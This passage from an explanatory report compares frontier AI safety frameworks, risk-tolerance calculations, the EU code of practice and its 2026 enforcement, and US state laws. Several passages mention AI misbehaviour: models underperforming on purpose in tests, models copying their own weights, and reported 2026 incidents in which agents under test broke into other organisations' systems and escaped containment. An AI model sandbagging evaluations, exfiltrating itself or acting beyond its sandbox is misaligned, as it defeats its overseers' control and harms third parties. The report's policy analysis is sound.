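Some company frameworks also contain practices that the risk standards omit or rarely include. Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, while Microsoft and Anthropic have procedures for it. Microsoft also tests for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs a fuller assessment if it finds them, as an alert line requires. Guide 51 describes risk analysis in some detail but doesn't mention such triggers. The risk standards also rarely include testing by outsiders, which some frameworks do, or giving a model extra tools during tests so that the results reflect what people could later build with it.

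A company could therefore satisfy the three ISO documents with no alert line, no outside tests and no one to notify when a model does something alarming. This finding doesn't apply to every process document. NIST's framework recommends outside assessors, and the memo does not cover ISO/IEC 42001 in detail. An auditor who works only from the ISO risk standards will need to add these checks.

### The SaferAI scores

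Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and lowered the score where a company wrote "may" instead of "will". One researcher scored governance, another scored the remaining criteria, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The four groups of criteria count equally towards the total.

| Company | Finding risks | Criteria and analysis | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
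|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 10 |
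| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best of all twelve | 47 | 28 | 54 | 75 | 51 |

The last row shows the scores of a hypothetical company that adopted the best published wording on every criterion. It would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting wording that a competitor has already published. In criteria and analysis, however, even the best wording scores only 28 per cent. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Perhaps these leading companies could learn from the rest, or perhaps companies with weaker models can promise more because they don't expect to have to act on their promises soon.

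The low totals are less informative than they seem. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and three of its authors, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, also helped write the scoring study, so the scores measure how closely companies match SaferAI's own ideal. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, which came third. The study discloses this. It also acknowledges that it scores whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company that set its thresholds far too high could still do well.

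Small differences in rank mean very little. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind overall, but they tie at about 23 if governance is left out. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence beyond the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Anthropic's marks are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten. The study is still useful because it publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 marks, so readers can check the ones that matter to them.

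### Are threshold policies risk management done badly?

In 2023, soon after the first scaling policies appeared, critics with experience of safety standards argued that the purpose of risk management is to show that a risk is below a level set beforehand. The policies could not show this because they set no such level. They relied on symptoms, such as a model passing a test, without estimating how much harm would follow. When a policy called a danger "unlikely", the word could have meant 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, so if the harm then happened, nobody could tell bad judgement from bad luck.

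The critics also complained that the policies included no systematic search for dangers, even though past nuclear accidents had surprised the engineers who ran the plants. They objected to letting a company continue because its rivals were more reckless, since every company thinks it is one of the careful ones. They proposed starting from an existing risk management standard, adding the thresholds and tests to it, and having an independent panel estimate the yearly chance of theft or catastrophic misuse.

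Defenders, some of whom had helped to write or promote the policies, agreed that the tests were rough and that voluntary promises could not replace regulation. They argued that a concrete promise gives officials and the public something definite to criticise and strengthen, and that governments can more easily impose a rule on a few stragglers when most companies already accept it. They also expected dangerous capabilities to improve together, so that tests for a few would give warning of those missing from the list. The main disagreement was over whether a weak policy now makes a strong law later more or less likely.

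Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, also start from the premise that capabilities rise together, but they conclude that, if so, a model that crosses one listed threshold has plausibly crossed others that nobody listed, and safeguards against the listed danger may do nothing about those. This seems right to me as far as safeguards go, because correlated capabilities help a company notice that a model is becoming dangerous but not work out what to protect against.

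The three wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that is very pessimistic about advanced AI, though they speak only for themselves. Their main criticism is that companies write as if tests revealed what a model can do, when a test shows only what the testers managed to get it to do. Where Anthropic stated that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for all its current models, they would insert "we believe". They want each company to estimate its chances of failing to anticipate, to detect and to contain a dangerous capability, and then state the remaining risk. If the invented developer put each of those failures at 10 per cent and treated them as independent, the chance of at least one would be 27 per cent. A developer that makes no such estimate is implicitly treating that chance as close to zero.

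The Frontier Model Forum in effect answers for the industry that conventional risk management may not be adequate for dangers that have not yet appeared. Risk estimates therefore remain mostly qualitative, and the numbers that exist tend to come from experts rather than past accidents. The forum also points out that frameworks have a second kind of threshold, for whether a model is acceptable once its safeguards are in place. This addresses the complaint that companies ignore residual risk only in form, because the wording the forum cites does not quantify that risk. The forum says that deciding how much risk is acceptable needs public debate.

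Later policies have met some of these objections. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biology is far more specific than "unlikely", and OpenAI now treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which answers part of MIRI's criticism of its 2023 framework. OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical capability also put the burden of proof where the critics wanted it. However, no company has supplied the missing likelihoods, and OpenAI has weakened its commitment to searching for new dangers. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk and called its own list almost certainly incomplete, but Stelling and colleagues no longer found this commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also adopted clauses about less careful rivals, with conditions attached.

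The defenders can point out that European and Californian law now refers to companies' frameworks, much as they predicted. But California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

### Setting the tolerable risk first

To fix this, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies define a limit on risk, use it to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when they decide about a model. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate. Campos and colleagues add that the risk tolerance and a model's level of danger together determine the minimum strength of its safeguards, and that fixing any two of these three determines the third.

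The invented developer tolerates 5 expected deaths a year, and its scenario is an outbreak that kills 10,000 people, so it can accept a yearly likelihood of up to 5 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. It has estimated that its new model, with an adjusted score of 70, would carry a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 without safeguards. If its experts also judge that the likelihood rises tenfold for every 20 points, the model would reach the 1 in 2,000 limit at a score of about 64.

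| Adjusted score (all figures invented) | Yearly likelihood without safeguards | Expected deaths a year | Share of the risk that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | None |
| 64 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | None |
| 70 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 84 | 1 in 200 | 50 | 90% |
| 90 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 95% |

An auditor would conclude that the developer's capability threshold of 70 contradicts its own risk tolerance. A model with an adjusted score of 69 would need no new safeguards under the policy, yet it would be expected to cause nearly 9 deaths a year. The table also gives a stopping point, which the original policy lacked. The developer's safeguards remove 90 per cent of the risk, which is not enough to meet the tolerance above a score of 84, so beyond that score the developer must improve them or stop.

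Every figure depends on the estimate of 1 in 1,000. If the true likelihood is ten times higher, the whole table shifts by 20 points, lowering the threshold to 44 and the stopping point to 64. The developer's previous model, at 50, should then already have had safeguards, and its new one should not be released. If the true likelihood is ten times lower, the threshold rises to 84 and the present policy is needlessly strict. The range from 44 to 84 covers every model the developer has built and probably its next one.

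To improve risk estimates, Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise. The experts might be asked which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to show that it could raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Success at that task would then correspond to an estimated increase in real-world risk, which a pass mark on an ordinary benchmark does not. The survey can expose disagreement and remove careless errors, but experts who have never seen such an attack may still all be wrong in the same direction.

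Where severity is hard to measure, the same proposal allows a company to describe the harm in words and put a number only on its likelihood. Its illustrative limit is a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the chance stayed at 10 per cent every year, the probability of at least one such attack within ten years would be about 65 per cent, so the number needs public scrutiny.

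Limits set for each company can also add up to more risk than anyone intended. Twelve developers that each used the invented tolerance of 5 expected deaths a year would together accept 60. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related problem, "risk creep", where many models each add a little risk but none adds enough to cross a threshold. Campos and colleagues say a tolerance should express the total risk society accepts from AI systems, and that regulators should ideally set it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also consider regulators the most legitimate choice, partly because someone has to decide how far benefits and the cost of safeguards may justify risk.

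The two proposals differ on how strictly a company should follow its own risk estimates. Campos and colleagues would have it halt development whenever its safeguards fall short of what the risk tolerance requires. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are unreliable and a company with a model to sell has an incentive to produce low ones. As long as a tenfold error can move the threshold by a total of 40 points, the second position is safer to write into a policy. The capability threshold then stays binding, and the company uses the risk estimate to check whether the threshold is roughly in the right place.

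The hypothetical developer could apply this by immediately lowering its threshold from 70 to 64, as its own best guess requires, and publishing the table with the names of the experts behind it. It would then have to explain why it had not chosen 44. It might answer that it trusts its experts, or that a threshold of 44 would have held back a model that seems to have done no harm. Outsiders could dispute either answer, which they can't do if the developer publishes only the number 70.

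## Combining both structures: the EU code of practice step by step

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to write capability thresholds and to run most of a management system around them. They also have to send their reasoning to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides these promises into ten commitments, each with numbered measures.

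### Two articles of the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider, the company that places the model on the EU market, must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 55 doesn't mention capability thresholds, so the code could have included only a management system.

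Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a written quality management system. It must include procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reports and record-keeping, and a list of who is responsible for what. The requirement resembles ISO/IEC 42001 and does not address dangerous capabilities. That works for hiring software, because its provider can test whether it does its one job accurately and fairly, but dangerous capabilities are a more natural starting point for a general-purpose model. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, legislators have also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as employment and to August 2028 for safety components in products.

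### What each structure contributes

| Commitment | From the threshold side | From the management side |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Trigger points for tests; tiers and the safeguards planned for each; forecasts of when the next tier will be reached | Assessment of the framework at least every 12 months; a changelog |
| 2. Finding risks | Four named risks that every signatory must cover | A structured search for others; scenarios for each |
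| 3. Analysing risks | Model evaluations | Risk modelling; estimates of probability and severity; monitoring after release |
| 4. Accepting risks | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one not yet reached; going ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Risk criteria with a justification; a judgement on overall risk; a safety margin |
| 5. Safety | Safeguards that match the tier | Tests of whether the safeguards hold under attack |
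| 6. Security | Protection that can rise with capability | A stated goal, outside reviews, staff checks |
| 7. Model Report | The case for going ahead, and what would undo it | Regular updates |
| 8. Responsibility | None | Four assigned responsibilities; resources; risk culture |
| 9. Incidents | None | Tracking, deadlines and analysis of causes |
| 10. Records | None | Documents kept for ten years; published summaries |

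Several entries could sit in either column. Safety margins, for example, are common in engineering, and some threshold policies have them too.

### Writing the framework and assigning responsibility

A signatory starts with its Safety and Security Framework, the code's name for a frontier safety framework. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it.

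The framework has to describe and justify "trigger points", the occasions on which the company will run quick tests. A company might choose a date, an amount of training compute, or the moment a model gains a new tool. A trigger point differs from an alert line, which is a score. The code calls for fuller assessment when the quick tests give reason for it, but the company decides what score counts as a reason. The invented developer could use its alert line of 55 for this, though the code doesn't require an alert line or testing every three months.

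Commitment 8 comes late in the text, but a company needs it early because the framework must describe who does what. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- Oversight goes to a board committee or a similar independent body.
- Ownership goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring goes to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
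- Assurance goes to someone like a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

A company that does all this, as far as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met the measure. Separating the second and third roles addresses a problem in the invented developer's case, where someone who wants the launch might also decide that the score fell just short. However, the code doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto. Under Measure 8.2, the people responsible also need money, staff, information and computing power, since a risk team can't test a frontier model properly without computing power. Measure 8.3 suggests indicators of risk culture, such as anonymous staff surveys and no retaliation against employees who inform the authorities.

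The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying, which suggests that the division of roles was not fully clear. It adds a detailed checklist and notes that the measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

At least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, the company must assess its framework. It must check whether its processes suit the models it expects to have over the next year, and whether it has followed its own rules. It must record any breaches and their causes, and plan remedies if more are likely. This resembles clauses 9 and 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, except that the rules being checked include tiers. The changelog must give reasons for every change, so a signatory that dropped a number from a threshold, as Google DeepMind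 did in version 3.0 of its framework, would now have to explain the change to the AI Office.

### Finding risks and estimating them

Every signatory must assess the four risks named in Appendix 1.4: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The company must also search for others. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then determines which are systemic for its model. It has to take account of incidents, near misses and anything the AI Office has told it. Stelling and colleagues found this search almost entirely missing from companies' own frameworks.

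For each risk, the company writes scenarios, gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The tests must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Testers must try at least as hard as the relevant attackers would, and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The invented developer's 100 fixed questions would satisfy neither requirement by themselves.

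Outside evaluators must normally take part too. A company can go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Signatories also promise to give independent evaluators access after release. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise of this kind.

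The "similarly safe" provision saves work but could let risk build up gradually. A model qualifies if its scores on light tests are at most slightly higher than the reference model's and it has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. If it also completes the full assessment, it can apparently serve as the reference for the next model. Many small increases in risk might then add up to a large one. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this because its baseline is fixed.

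### Where tiers meet other criteria

Commitment 4 combines the two structures. For each risk, the company must normally define measurable systemic risk tiers. It must base them at least on what the model can do, and may add the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company may use a different kind of criterion only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk isn't one of the four in Appendix 1.4.

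Large-scale discrimination shows why the exception exists. The danger depends mainly on whether a model treats groups differently and how many employers or lenders use it, so a more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous. A limit on the difference in error rates between groups would be a more sensible criterion than a capability tier.

The code requires measurable tiers for the four named risks, even where measurement is poor. Google DeepMind still labels its threshold for manipulation exploratory, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has none. Both companies have signed the code, so both must give the AI Office measurable tiers for manipulation. OpenAI would have to set its tiers out in another document, perhaps one that only the AI Office has seen. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that just before enforcement began, OpenAI had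 described how its practices match the code.

A signatory compares each risk with the criteria it has set, leaves a safety margin, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2 it will "only proceed" with development, release or use if they are. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and repeat risk identification, analysis and acceptance. This is stricter than Google DeepMind's framework, which doesn't explicitly commit the company to halting training. But the specific steps listed under the measure all concern release, such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. They don't include halting a training run, so a company could argue that it may keep training while it builds the safeguards.

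### Safeguards and the report

Safety measures under Commitment 5 have to withstand deliberate attack and suit the way the company distributes the model. For example, filters that work well on a company's own servers have no effect when anyone can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

For security, the company names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves, and outside groups without state backing. The code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. A tester could imitate that group, but would find it much harder to test a goal like "strong protection against theft". The appendix lists measures such as encryption, background checks and a register of every copy of the weights. A company may substitute its own measures if they achieve the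 same objective.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if at least one freely downloadable model is more capable, since a thief would gain little. Companies' clauses about careless rivals rest on the same reasoning, but this exemption is narrower because it covers only theft.

All of this goes into a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the day of release. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, give the size of its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also report test results, with at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random so that the company can't show only its model's best behaviour. The company publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

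### The invented developer signs the code

Suppose the invented developer signs the code and keeps its biology threshold of 70 as its only tier. Its new model scores 60, which the 10-point allowance raises to 70, so the model reaches the tier.

The model has now reached every tier in the developer's framework, so the developer must add a higher one. It sets the new tier at a score of 85 and has to justify that number. It estimates that its present safeguards keep the risk within its tolerance only up to a score of 84, so they would no longer be enough at 85.

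The developer must also forecast when it will have a model beyond the tier it has just reached. For planning, it most needs the date it expects to pass 85. Its scores rise by 20 points every six months, so a gain of 15 takes about four and a half months. If it thinks the next model might gain 10 to 30 points, the estimate ranges from three to nine months. Either way, it has to begin work on stronger safeguards now.

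Next, the developer assesses its current model. Without safeguards, the expected toll is twice its tolerance, so it can't release the model. It adds filters, refusal training and customer checks, has its 30 outside testers attack them for 40 hours each, and repeats the assessment. It may reuse parts of the first assessment that still hold, but it must consider whether the safeguards can be removed, for instance by a customer who retrains the model. If the safeguards work as expected, the residual risk falls within the tolerance and the developer may release the model.

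The result depends heavily on the safety margin. The 10-point margin accounts only for weak testing, but the code also asks a company to consider capability gains after the assessment and safeguards that fail. Allowing for a tenfold error in the likelihood estimate, which is worth 20 points on the developer's scale, would put the model at 90, above the tier the developer has just written. Even with the present safeguards, a model at 90 would be expected to cause 10 deaths a year, so the developer couldn't release it. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and to take such uncertainties into account but gives no figure, so a company that wants to release the model has an obvious reason to keep the margin at 10 points.

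Time is the other constraint. The drafters consider 20 business days suitable for most evaluations. A developer with no outside evaluator might first hold a public call, for which the drafters also give 20 business days as an example. The call and the evaluation would together take eight weeks, nearly a third of the developer's six-month cycle, so the developer should start looking for an evaluator before training ends.

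Finally, the developer files its Model Report. It may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It would normally have to update the report for its most capable model every six months, unless a more capable one is due within a month. Since it finishes a model every six months, it could go for years without filing a routine update. A serious incident or a material change to the model would still require one.

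### Reporting incidents

After a serious incident, a signatory must send a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved or reasonably suspecting it:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

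The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The drafters ask companies to keep records beforehand because the information that explains an accident is often scattered, and some of it may have been overwritten by the time anyone looks for it.

The code sets no separate reporting deadline for near misses. A company must consider them when it identifies risks, and may have to reassess its framework or update its Model Report because of them. But a model that escaped its test environment without causing harm might never appear in an incident report.

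### How the drafts changed

The text went through three public drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The first named six systemic risks, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The third dropped those two and gave companies wide discretion over whether to consider any risks beyond the remaining four. Members of the European Parliament and civil society groups objected that this made protection of fundamental rights voluntary. The final text kept the four named risks but required every signatory to search for others across all five types of risk. It mentions automated AI research only as part of loss of control and in the list of capabilities that can give rise to risk. The drafters also cut the safety and security commitments from sixteen to ten.

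Their recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, give general reasons for the code's flexibility but not for individual changes, so the link to those objections is an inference. Samwald and colleagues call the choice of the most effective methods an "evolving challenge", and they want companies that reach the same safety by more efficient means to get credit. They tie scrutiny to the size of the risk. Where data are too poor for a complete assessment, they appeal to the precautionary principle and conclude that companies should consider current trends in research and adoption when identifying risks.

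The recitals do not explain why the tiers are based on capabilities, but the choice probably draws on research by two of the vice-chairs. Markus Anderljung co-wrote the proposal to set capability thresholds with the help of risk estimates, and Marta Ziosi co-wrote the memo comparing companies' frameworks with the ISO standards. Commitment 4 resembles the proposal, and the steps around it (identification, analysis and acceptance) closely follow the ISO 31000 process.

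### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Many of the 21 are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so they would not need the safety chapter.

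Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, G42, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver are also not listed as signatories. Providers that don't sign remain subject to Article 55, but they lose the simpler route to showing compliance. Signatories can still be found in breach, because the drafters state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

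### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that the Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser, alongside a panel of 60 independent experts.

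The AI Office had already begun to interpret the code in July, when it met the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs, to discuss "marginal-risk" clauses. These clauses let a company relax its safeguards because similar models are already available. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office said that companies may use them only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The code's text doesn't mention these clauses, so this is an early case of the regulator narrowing what companies may write in their own frameworks. OpenAI's version, which requires rigorous confirmation and public acknowledgement, looks easier to defend under these requirements than Google DeepMind's.

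The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

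The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which agents under test at the two companies broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had answered the first requests and that the office had sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November. Investigations were a possible later step, though some reports in October had already referred to an investigation of the two companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

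Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The code's reporting rule may partly explain the Commission's incomplete picture, because it covers serious incidents, while the AI Office asked about all breaches of containment, which would include near misses.

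Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these events, because the models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If courts accept that reading, the AI Office can act after a model escapes but not against the weak test environment that let it out. Signatories promise to isolate models during development, but the code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act, so the Commission probably couldn't fine a company for breaking a promise about a stage the Act doesn't cover.

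By early December, the Commission had made public only requests for information. It had announced no fines and no findings that any company's tiers or risk criteria were inadequate.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Signatories still write their own acceptance criteria. The two invented developers, one tolerating 5 expected deaths a year and the other 0.1, could both sign the code and use the same tier at 70. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has the same gap. But the AI Office, unlike an ISO auditor, has two grounds to object. Each company must justify how its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and its tiers must be "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. With a dozen justifications to compare, the AI Office could ask the most lenient company why its criteria differ from the others.

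Comparing them may be difficult, though. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. She writes that what counts as safe, which result is conclusive and when to stop testing are decisions, and that companies don't have to disclose them as such. The last point is a little strong, since the Model Report must contain a detailed justification and the safety margins. It applies better to the public, who see only a summary.

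The company has even more discretion in how it estimates risk. Measure 3.4 accepts a qualitative estimate, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. Critics attacked such vague wording in 2023. The invented developer could call both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year "unlikely", though only the second is within its tolerance. A company can therefore meet the estimation measure without showing that its tier is set at the right level of risk.

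The drafters could reply that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well, and that an inaccurate number might mislead more than a verbal description. They also included a requirement that could tighten the rule over time. Companies must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for testing, risk modelling and estimation, a standard the glossary places beyond best practice. If one company develops a credible way to quantify biological risk, the others may have to match it. The framework as a whole must also be state-of-the-art, but the tiers within it only have to be "appropriate", so the pressure to improve is weakest on how much risk to accept.

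A company can also follow the chapter's structure without doing much to reduce risk. METR (2025) published a template framework, drawn mainly from the chapter, that companies can copy and fill in. METR warned that it didn't believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. It also said the template might not fully comply, so its warning doesn't prove that the code is flawed. But an AI Office official who receives a framework with every heading in place still has to ask where the numbers came from.

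Martino Lena's remedy is a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, which would make companies' decisions visible without telling them how to decide. The invented developer's entry might record a margin of 10 points, a tolerance of 5 deaths a year and a likelihood estimated by its own experts. The rival's entry would show the same test with a tolerance of 0.1 deaths a year, and the AI Office could ask why the tolerances differ.

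## What United States laws and the White House accord ask for

California's attorney general could take the invented developer to court for releasing a model without the promised safeguards after it had reached the threshold of 70. The EU's AI Office could argue that 70 is the wrong number, but California law gives the attorney general no ground to do so. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, and the main federal document on companies' own controls is a voluntary accord from September 2026.

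### What California requires in a framework

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (official text reproduced in GovBuddy's legislative database, *SB 53*, 2025). The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount of computation.

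A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework that describes its approach to ten matters. Two outline an if-then commitment: how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards in response to the results. The other eight, which would fit in a management system, are standards, review before release, outside assessors, updates, protection of model weights, incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

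SB 53 doesn't specify how precise or strict the thresholds must be. A company could hardly comply without any thresholds, but OpenAI's "holistic judgment" would probably satisfy the law. The law also doesn't require companies to publish a risk tolerance, so the invented developer could keep its limit of 5 expected deaths a year private.

California's law defines the harm more exactly. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The definition excludes information only if people can find it in similar form from sources other than general-purpose AI models, so a developer can't dismiss a danger because a rival's model gives the same answers. The risk must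 also be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no likelihood at which a risk becomes material.

### Stopping, fines and changes

California's SB 53 imposes no general duty to stop work. A company must describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides on a release, but the law doesn't specify what follows if they are inadequate. Although companies don't have to make if-then commitments, they must comply with their own frameworks, so a company that promises in its framework to halt and then carries on breaks the law.

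The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be at least €15 million. If a month's delay would cost the hypothetical developer $10 million in sales, a single fine would be cheaper than waiting, though bad publicity might deter it more than the fine.

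A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Read literally, this would let the invented developer raise its threshold from 70 to 80, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The developer's own rule would prevent this, because it applies looser terms only to models whose training begins after those terms are published. California could enforce that rule because it is in the framework.

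### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version resembles California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both require frameworks that explain how a developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California usually gives them 15 days. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, legislators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from the New York bill and lowered its fines.

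New York may nevertheless become the stricter state over time, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules that add detail (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office might, for instance, ask developers to explain their thresholds more fully, though the extent of its powers is untested in practice.

Illinois adopted the same basic model in SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the yearly independent audit as the law's main advance on those of the other two states. The audits start in 2028, a year after the law takes effect. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed, says auditors must judge whether the company complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there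 are material gaps. The company publishes a summary. According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier, fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### California's auditor laws and the White House accord

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers, and they may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

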